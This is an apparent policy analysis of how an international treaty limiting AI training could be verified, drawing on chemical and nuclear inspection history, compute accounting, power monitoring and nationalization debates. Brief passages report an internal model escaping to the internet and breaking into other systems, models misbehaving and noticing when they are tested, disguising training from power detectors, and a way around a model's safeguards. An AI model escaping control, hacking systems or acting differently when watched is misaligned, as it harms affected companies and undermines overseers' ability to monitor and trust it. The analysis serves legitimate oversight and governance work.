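An employee can report a false declaration only if they know what the company declared, so Baker and colleagues would let staff see parts of it in confidence. Under their proposal, the company would also regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control. Because many people would go, the company couldn't tell who had reported something. In interviews, inspectors would look for inconsistent accounts and keep to an agreed list of topics to protect trade secrets.

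These methods need no new technology, and they are the only ones with much chance of detecting banned research that uses few chips. Officials learned of South Korea's secret uranium experiments in a similar way, by asking scientists what they had done. But a government could restrict the work to a few loyal people, and automation may make this easier. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to be able to do all of their companies' research by about 2028. Inspectors would then have fewer researchers to interview, although data centres would still need builders and technicians.

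### Electricity and other outside signs

Satellites can detect large data centres, and infrared cameras can pick up their heat, but neither shows what the chips are doing. Total electricity use doesn't show it either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a climate simulation can draw as much power as AI training. Software that also used data from inside the cluster, such as network traffic, identified training correctly 95 percent of the time.

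The pattern of electricity use over time is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96 percent of runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs over a full day of observation. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed about two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

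Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current of a real chip for 23.4 hours. Software that had learned the pattern of permitted work detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspectorate couldn't send a team each time, so it would have to look for many chips behaving oddly at the same time.

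Inspectors would also have to supervise the first recording, from which the software learns what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the software might later fail to detect training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for auditing cloud companies that also works here:

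computing = top speed × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Baker and colleagues put it at around 50 percent for well-run training. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster could do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, roughly three times what DeepSeek-R1 took.

Suppose the company says its chips were idle for 10 percent of the month because of repairs, and the inspectors can't check this. If the chips were training a model during that time, they could have done 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow for any single run. Whether a 10 percent gap is serious depends on the size of the cluster and the limit in the treaty.

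| Declared chips | Computing in a month | Share of the month needed for a 10^24 run | Time to do 10^26 in a hidden 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 77% | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.7% | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.8% | 8 months |

If the limit were 10^26 operations, which American and other regulators have used as a threshold for extra scrutiny, inspectors could tolerate considerable uncertainty about a cluster of 10,000 chips. If it were 10^24, a company with 100,000 chips could break the limit by hiding less than six hours of work. No accounting of chip time is likely to be that precise, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

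A power meter should catch most false claims of downtime, because idle chips use much less electricity. False claims about utilization are harder to catch. If the company declares a run that would take the whole month at 40 percent utilization but its chips achieve 50 percent, the run finishes in 24 days. The company could then use the other six days for 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared computation, and the chips would look busy all month.

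Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume that the declared work ran efficiently, and ask about any chip time left over. An honest company with inefficient software would then appear to be cheating. They suggest that the inspectorate could help such a company run its chips better. This would be an unusual role for an arms inspector, and some governments would object to it as a transfer of technology.

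### The powers governments already have

Governments can already demand some of this information from private developers, and the EU has the strongest powers to do so. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The arrangement resembles Euratom, under which the Commission deals directly with nuclear companies. The AI Act also covers American developers that sell in Europe. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts testing of unreleased models beyond the Commission's reach, which would exclude much of what inspectors under an arms treaty would want to check.

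In the United States, the states have acted first. According to the Institute for Progress, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal-only models as well. California's law also protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and broke into other companies' systems.

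In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require by law yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The company normally hires and pays these auditors, so they are a weaker check than OPCW inspectors, but an audited company will have its records in order.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. The act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures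 would take 18 months to start.

An American treaty on AI would need a further law to admit foreign inspectors, with something like the consent and warrant procedure in the 1998 chemical weapons act. The state laws would make that law easier to write, because they already define which developers are large enough to be covered and what they must report. Evaluators inside the companies would help even more, because they could serve as the escorts and technical experts that a National Authority provides under the CWC. The federal government currently has few people who could do that job.

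### Who is asking for verification

Some of the pressure for verification comes from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws sent a letter asking the companies to agree on a framework for pacing that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly 2026).

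The chemical manufacturers also supported a treaty before it existed, but they had already stopped making the weapons it banned. AI companies would be accepting limits on their main business, so their support is more surprising. So far, though, they have only endorsed developing the tools, which requires little of them.

The Institute for Progress is somewhat cautious about the letter's claims but agrees that the government should prepare. It thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies now, using only the threat of legal action. An international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, because the more precise tools aren't ready. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification.

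It recommends that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, set up a consortium with industry to develop the tools. The consortium would provide advanced chips for experiments, since a single rack can cost more than $3 million, and would eventually build a data centre designed for verification from the start. It would also run a competition in which teams sign mock agreements about their own small clusters and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for catching others. This would be a harsher version of the chemical weapons negotiators' trial inspections, because the hosts would be trying to cheat.

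Under the plan, intelligence agencies would also look for large undeclared data centres abroad. They might have to do most of the checking if governments wanted an agreement before the other tools were ready.

The Institute for Progress admits that foreign governments may put less trust in tools the American government helped develop. It would involve other countries if possible, but thinks speed matters more. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, published designs and take apart randomly chosen devices to look for anything hidden. These steps would take longer, but without them China has no reason to let American meters into its data centres.

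## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that the nuclear comparison fails where it matters. A bomb programme needs large plants that inspectors can visit and rare materials that they can weigh. AI developers use commercially available chips and mostly public methods, and their product is a file. How much this matters depends on what a treaty would limit.

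### No agreed measure of danger

An inspector can weigh plutonium and identify sarin by its formula, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Tests of ability also become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent five years later. Companies have since stopped reporting the score, which can hardly pass 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

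In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a yardstick that doesn't run out in this way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next)

A model that predicts text better has a lower loss. If it always gives the right next piece of text a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code, and proposed that developers agree on a loss they won't go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea, calling perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the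 first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the figures but saw three drawbacks in using them for a limit. The main one is that developers measure loss after a model's first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability by rewarding the model for good results on practice tasks. Kaplan's evidence came partly from OpenAI's own models. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

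| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss therefore gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Kaplan, quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

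Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do once a limit existed. *Anthropic's Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curve* (Machine Heart, 2026), a Chinese report on the post, explains that a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing the last steps of the first stage of training. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. A company might also train a smaller model and then use far more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. Of four recent Claude models, the one with the smallest base model misbehaved most in Anthropic's automated tests, and the one with the largest misbehaved least. Kaplan called this preliminary, since the largest model was also the best at noticing when it was being tested.

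The two companies' losses can't be compared either, because each measures its own on different text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces, which lowers their loss per piece. An inspectorate could fix this by scoring every model on the same secret text and averaging per character. A developer could still make its model look worse than it is, which a nuclear operator can't do with plutonium, because it weighs the same however it was made. Kaplan would combine several measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check these measures.

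This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits capability directly. A treaty can instead limit something countable, just as the IAEA counts nuclear material rather than trying to measure how close a country is to a bomb. For AI, the obvious thing to count is computing, though the amount of computing may not remain a good guide to danger.

### Limits that go out of date

CWC members first amended the treaty's lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need new rules much more often.

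Developers keep finding methods that need less computing to reach a given ability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. California and New York use 10^26 as the threshold for the strictest duties they place on developers. According to Machine Heart, Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run.

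Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a fixed limit of 10^26 operations would allow a model as capable as one that once took 8 × 10^26. To keep the same models out of reach, the treaty would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10^25. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the new limit in about a month, compared with nearly eight months for the original, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Setting the limit a hundred times below the dangerous level at the start would delay the need to lower it by less than seven years.

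A model can also gain new abilities without another training run, by computing for longer on each question (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Daley still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring in the near term, as a warning sign.

A treaty could give an expert body the power to lower its limits, but the IAEA's board has a similar power to amend the Additional Protocol's equipment lists, and those have proved hard to update. Inspectors could also track all the computing a company does. Kaplan says that computing is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments and reinforcement learning, even if no single run is enormous. Tracking it all would require much wider access than checking declared runs. Of all the differences, this one weakens the comparison most, because it makes a treaty less effective even when everyone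 obeys it.

### A model is a file

Material accounting works because an operator can't ship plutonium and still have it, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place. If a company starts the year with one model, declares no transfers and ends the year with one model, its books balance, even if an employee has sent a copy abroad. Koonin gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a memory card.

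AI inspectors would also have less time to act. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month, because turning it into a weapon takes time. Anyone who already has suitable chips can run a stolen model the same day. Daley writes that inspectors who discover a banned training run after the developer has copied the model have provided "information, not a warning".

The nuclear industry has also lost secrets to theft, as when Khan and Stemmler took centrifuge designs. But a thief with those designs still needs years to build the centrifuges and enrich uranium, whereas a stolen AI model is already the finished product.

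A treaty that tried to track finished models the way the IAEA tracks plutonium would fail, because models can be copied. Copying is a smaller problem for a treaty that limits training, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks before there is anything to copy. Running a model for millions of users, or as a large team of agents, also takes many chips, so counting chips would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model.

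### Chemicals are dual-use too

AI has both good and bad uses, but so do the materials and equipment that chemical and nuclear inspectors monitor. People often contrast AI with chemical weapons on this point. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, for example, note that sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. But chips correspond to the ingredients and reactors used to make sarin, not to sarin itself. Those have large civilian uses, which is why the OPCW inspects private industry. All but 28 of the plants open to its inspection are covered because of chemicals outside the most restricted list. Uranium centrifuges are dual-use as well.

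Daley relies on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can tell a weapon from a civilian product and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to tell from civilian facilities and are separate from ordinary industry. Biotechnology is hard on both measures, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. The treaty against biological weapons still has no inspectorate. Daley places AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, and the chemical industry seems to belong there as well.

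Inspectors who find an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical know they have found a violation, but a training run contains no substance that marks it as forbidden. A second difference, Koonin argues, is that a limit on training would not only restrict AI companies' main business but also require countries to forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Koonin expects opposition from doctors, farmers and software developers to make such restraint politically unsustainable.

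This objection is stronger than the usual one about dual use, but how strong it is depends on the treaty. A limit that affects only the largest training runs would leave existing models in use. Under the agreement that Daley analyses, there would be no cap, and the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, so that neither is taken by surprise.

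### Chips that nobody has counted

Developers had bought millions of advanced chips before anyone proposed a register, and smugglers have moved some of them to unknown locations. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On the assumptions used earlier for a declared cluster, 140,000 chips working together could do 10^26 operations in about 17 days.

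Smuggled chips are unlikely to be in one place, but developers can train a model across several sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models, released in 2023, in more than one data centre. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, which is tiny by frontier standards but enough to need approval under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Daley points out that the parties would have to agree on how to add up the computation in a run that several firms or countries share, which no chemical or nuclear inspector has to do.

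Uncounted chips become less useful faster than uncounted plutonium, which stays usable for decades. Chips fail, and newer ones do the same work with less electricity. If inspectors registered every new chip at the factory, the hidden stock would matter less each year. Better training methods counteract this by letting old chips do more.

### Inspectors' pay, and spies

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, a large part of the €33 million that the OPCW planned to spend on all verification in 2026. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate's best staff might also be hoping for jobs at the companies they inspect.

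It wouldn't need many such people, though. Technicians can count chips, read power meters and check seals, much as IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies without being able to design a reactor. The scarce skill is working out whether a company's code and records match what it declared.

Espionage is harder to deal with. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects a similar problem with AI, made worse by AI itself. Even total computing figures, combined with satellite images, electricity data and job advertisements, could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly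 a country could expand its computing. A government that fears this will share less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Better analysis can catch more cheating, but it also makes the same data more useful to a spy.

Companies are already cautious with friendly inspectors. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published report, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still see that evidence and publish its main conclusions, which is roughly how the OPCW treats company secrets. The difference is that the Chinese government would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

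*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most careful answer to these worries. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and nearly every country disclosed its civilian nuclear sites. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty, though weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. Baker thought secrecy and cost would be no worse for AI than for nuclear weapons if governments first developed ways to check chips without revealing anything else, and built a limited system that they could expand quickly. Three years later, the chip checks are still at the research stage, so this condition has not been met. Baker also thought that governments would accept only less burdensome inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons because they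 saw AI as a lower priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

### What makes AI easier to inspect

Only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. Koonin describes frontier AI as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, which is true of AI research in general but not of training these models. Very few companies can make advanced chips, whereas thousands of factories make the kinds of chemicals the CWC covers. A frontier data centre is also far easier to see than a nerve agent workshop, since it needs a large building, heavy cooling and as much power as a town.

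There would probably be fewer sites to inspect as well. There is no agreed count, but the supply of chips limits the number. Nvidia shipped up to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, by the estimate mentioned earlier. The table shows how many sites of each size that many chips could fill, and how long one site of each size would take to complete a run of 10^24 or 10^26 operations.

| Chips at each site | Most sites that 2 million chips could fill | Time for 10^24 | Time for 10^26 |
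|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 5.5 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 100 | 20,000 | 7.7 months | 64 years |

If a treaty covered only sites with at least 10,000 chips, 2 million chips could fill at most 200 sites, compared with the 5,072 plants open to OPCW inspection. Visiting all 200 every month would take about 2,400 visits a year, roughly as many inspections as the IAEA makes. Many more chips are in use now, but even 20 million could fill at most 2,000 such sites, and the actual number would be lower because the biggest sites hold far more than 10,000 chips.

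The advantage disappears if the limit has to be low. A site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that could do 10^26 operations within a year, so a treaty with that limit could mostly ignore smaller sites. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a site with 100 chips could break it in under eight months. Inspectors would then have up to 20,000 sites to watch for every 2 million chips, about four times the number of chemical plants open to OPCW inspection.

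## Would nationalizing AI development make a treaty easier to verify?

The number of sites an AI inspectorate would have to watch depends mainly on how low the treaty sets its limit on training. A government might also reduce the inspectors' work by merging its AI companies into one state project.

### The case for one project

A single project would give inspectors a simple rule. If the law let only one organization carry out large training runs, any large run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out which company had permission for which run.

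A merger would also remove a motive to cheat. An AI company that obeys a treaty limit can lose customers to a rival that secretly breaks it, so each company has reason to cheat and to suspect the others. The managers of a state project might still want to break the limit to impress their superiors, but obeying it wouldn't bankrupt the project.

Nationalizing AI development would give other governments one party to hold responsible. When a private company breaks a limit, its government can say, perhaps truthfully, that it didn't know. That excuse is less plausible for a state project, though governments still use it. South Korea, for example, said scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium without the government's knowledge.

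The head of a state project could stop a training run, open the records or send engineers to an interview the same day. A company can go to court, as Karl Kolb did when West Germany blocked its exports to Iraq, or move the work abroad. International bodies also have little direct authority over companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only "encourages" the private sector to obey the law.

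A state can also guard its secrets better. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University ranks a national project above private companies for security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Security matters for a treaty because a thief can use a stolen model outside the treaty's checks.

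The argument that nationalization would leave fewer sites to inspect is weaker, because merging companies would not by itself combine their data centres. A state project could gradually concentrate its chips. By Belfield's estimates, a million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide. But other data centres would still run models for ordinary customers, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was using those chips for training.

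### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The best historical support for this case is an American plan for controlling atomic energy. In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the problem, and the committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric.

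Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone offered "no prospect of security". Their main reason was rivalry between countries. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so a country could get close to a bomb without breaking the ban. Fearing this, its neighbours would have a reason to start secret work of their own.

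The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check staff as well as meters and accounts. They thought good scientists wouldn't want work that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. They also thought inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching, and couldn't search for a type of factory they had never heard of.

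They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and private firms could do safer work under licence, including running some power reactors. The consultants expected these reactors to supply about half of all atomic power. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for.

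The consultants correctly warned that enrichment plants might not always be huge, and centrifuges later made them much easier to hide. But they seem to have overestimated how many staff inspection needs. The IAEA now covers more than 700 facilities with fewer than 300 inspectors, helped by seals and cameras. Its task is easier than the one the consultants had in mind, though, because it does not try to show that the nuclear-armed states have stopped making weapons.

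The argument for a single international authority also applies to AI, but it doesn't support nationalization. Barnard and colleagues objected to dangerous work by "national governments (or by private organizations under their control)", and saw no hope of security if either did it. An American state project competing with a Chinese one would be the kind of rivalry they wanted to end. Their reasoning supports an international AI project, or a treaty that limits everyone's AI training.

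### What happened to the plan

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the US Department of Energy, he added penalties for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead to ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, which only the United States then had.

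The Soviet government had a reason to refuse the American plan. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme and left the United States far ahead until governments had worked out the details. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States carried out its first nuclear test since the war.

Ten members of the commission voted for the plan at the end of December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

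In 1946 the American and Soviet atomic programmes were already under state control, but the two countries still failed to agree on a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think any of several causes might have been enough to make the talks fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. State ownership may still have made verification easier in principle, but the talks never got far enough to test this.

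AI researchers often take a lesson from Baruch's failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the argument that rivals won't accept a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. The country that leads in AI would face this objection whether or not it owned its laboratories.

### Did private nuclear plants need a state monopoly first?

The United States nationalized atomic energy in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's bomb material and control of the plants that made it. Companies ran many of these plants as contractors. Congress let private firms own reactors under licence from 1954, but they had to lease their fuel from the government until a 1964 law let them own it. The IAEA began inspecting the privately owned Yankee power station that year.

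When private companies entered the nuclear industry, the government already had rules, trained staff and a record of who had which material. The record helps with accounting, because nobody can tell whether material is missing without knowing how much there was. There is no such record of AI chips.

The chemical industry never went through a state monopoly, yet thousands of its plants came under international inspection. The government didn't need to own the nuclear industry to keep track of the material either. It needed to know about every kilogram from the start and be able to punish anyone who hid some. Registering AI chips as they leave the factory could make new chips similarly easy to track. Nationalizing AI companies now would put the largest known stocks of chips in government hands, but a reporting law could reveal those too, and nationalization would not find the chips that smugglers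 have already moved.

### What inspectors could lose

The nuclear-armed states leave plants that do national security work off the lists they offer the IAEA, and American law lets the president refuse a chemical inspection on security grounds. A government that turned its AI companies into a defence project would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out of them. Better security could also make inspection harder, because rules like those Belfield describes at secret American sites keep out people such as foreign inspectors. Staff at those sites may have to be citizens, work in sealed rooms without windows and leave their phones outside.

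This problem can be solved. Under the START treaties, Russian and American officers could inspect each other's highly secret missile bases because the treaties limited those missiles. The nuclear-armed states' offers to accept IAEA inspection exempt weapons work because those offers don't limit it. A treaty that limited state AI projects could likewise require governments to admit inspectors. Persuading governments to sign it would be harder, since they would be exposing their own secrets instead of their companies'.

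Belfield thinks a national project could also conceal the start of a large training run more easily than a project shared among several countries. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its budget in a secret account, and Harry Truman learned the project's details only after becoming president.

Private industry has more people who might reveal cheating. Competitors and business partners have the expertise to notice it, and sometimes a reason to report it. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned US officials in 2026 about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, though Anthropic thought the problem was limited. Employees also testified against companies that had equipped Iraq.

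A state project could replace some of this. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a specialist team of auditors and a protected channel for staff who object to a decision, with a representative to speak for them without naming them. Existing government auditors could examine the project, but they probably lack the expertise to judge its safety work. The law that protects government whistleblowers covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove when experts disagree about AI risks. Reports through these channels would also go mainly to the project's own government, which may itself be cheating.

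Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 3 percent chance of breaking the treaty in a given year, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that each breach comes to light | Chance of at least one undetected breach |
|---|---|---|
| One secret state project | 50% | 1.5% |
| Five companies, with rivals and staff as good sources | 90% | 1.5% |
| Five companies, with rivals and staff as weaker sources | 70% | 4.4% |

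Five companies are as safe as one project in this example only if their breaches are discovered far more often. Nobody knows the real figures, and the chance of a breach may differ between a government and a company. In almost all the chemical and nuclear cases, the government itself wanted the weapon. If the main danger to the AI treaty is a government that cheats, nationalization wouldn't reduce it, and would give that government more direct control of the people who could expose it. Merging the companies makes more sense if the main danger is a company that deceives its own government.

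### The Chinese developers

If the United States nationalized its AI companies and China did not, verification would become easier for China's inspectors, who would have only one American project to deal with. American inspectors would still face Alibaba, DeepSeek and their Chinese competitors.

China might not follow. The Cairo Review argues that a state-owned Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to computing power. If Beijing wanted more control, it would probably start with tighter licensing, more party officials inside the companies and compulsory government access to models. It would take over a company only if these measures failed and the company had become too important to leave alone.

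Beijing is more likely to take over its AI laboratories if it thinks the United States is building a weapon. Chinese analysts already see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models as proof that Washington will override a company's safety commitments. American analysts often assume that Chinese laboratories are effectively state projects. An American takeover of private laboratories would strengthen Chinese suspicions, and both governments might then guard their AI secrets more closely.

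The two governments would negotiate a treaty whether or not they nationalized AI development, and each would then have to make its own developers comply. Two state projects might bargain more easily than a dozen companies would, but the companies wouldn't be negotiating the treaty.

### One project or several

*Should there be just one western AGI project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful comparison of a merged project with several competing ones. It covers racing, concentration of power and security, but includes little about treaty verification.

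Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers. But regulation could do some of this too, and competition gives companies reasons to criticize each other's safety. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power could give the United States a bigger lead and so more time to slow down, but bureaucracy might cancel out the gain, and China might speed up in response.

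Merging AI projects could improve or weaken security. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it sooner and harder. The government could also provide strong security to several companies without merging them.

They worry most about concentration of power. A merged project would have no Western competitor and closer ties to the White House, so a small group could more easily seize permanent control. Its founders could add checks and balances, but a later government could remove these more easily than it could remove competitors. Their best guess is that merging would be bad overall, and they warn against being confident that it would be good.

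They argue that a merger would leave fewer independent experts able to spot misconduct, which is also a loss for inspectors. They also argue that a bigger American lead could make a treaty more or less likely. The United States could slow down and still be ahead, but China would have more reason to see a treaty as a way of freezing it in second place.

### Designs between private companies and a state project

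Governments could choose several arrangements that stop short of a national project.

Under a licensing system, developers would stay private but need permission for their largest training runs. Belfield would enforce this by preventing companies that refuse oversight from buying enough chips for a large run. An unlicensed run would be a violation in itself, just as a run outside a state project would be. Inspectors would have more developers to check than under nationalization, and the regulator would have to be strong enough to withdraw a licence from a powerful company.

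Belfield proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build one large project together, modeled on the F-35 fighter program. As the project grew, it would get priority for new chips, and private developers would gradually join it. The partners would have to tell each other when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much computing it would use, and could pass some of this information on to China. Belfield also suggests that the project could become the main site for arms control inspections.

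Belfield ranks this partnership above both a national project and private companies on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The case for it also depends on training runs becoming too expensive for almost everyone, which looks less certain now that Anthropic has disclosed how little computing most of its 2026 models needed.

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors from almost anywhere could buy shares. Rival governments could buy shares too, with each country perhaps limited to 20 percent. The host government would promise not to seize the company, and some of the company's data centres might be abroad, which would make the government lose more if it broke that promise.

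The idea is to give other countries a stake in the project, not to make it easier to verify. Foreign shareholders would see the company's accounts and could ask questions, but they wouldn't see its training runs. Bostrom expects that a country such as China might still build its own AI, because the United States could restrict what the company sold abroad. A treaty would therefore still need inspectors.

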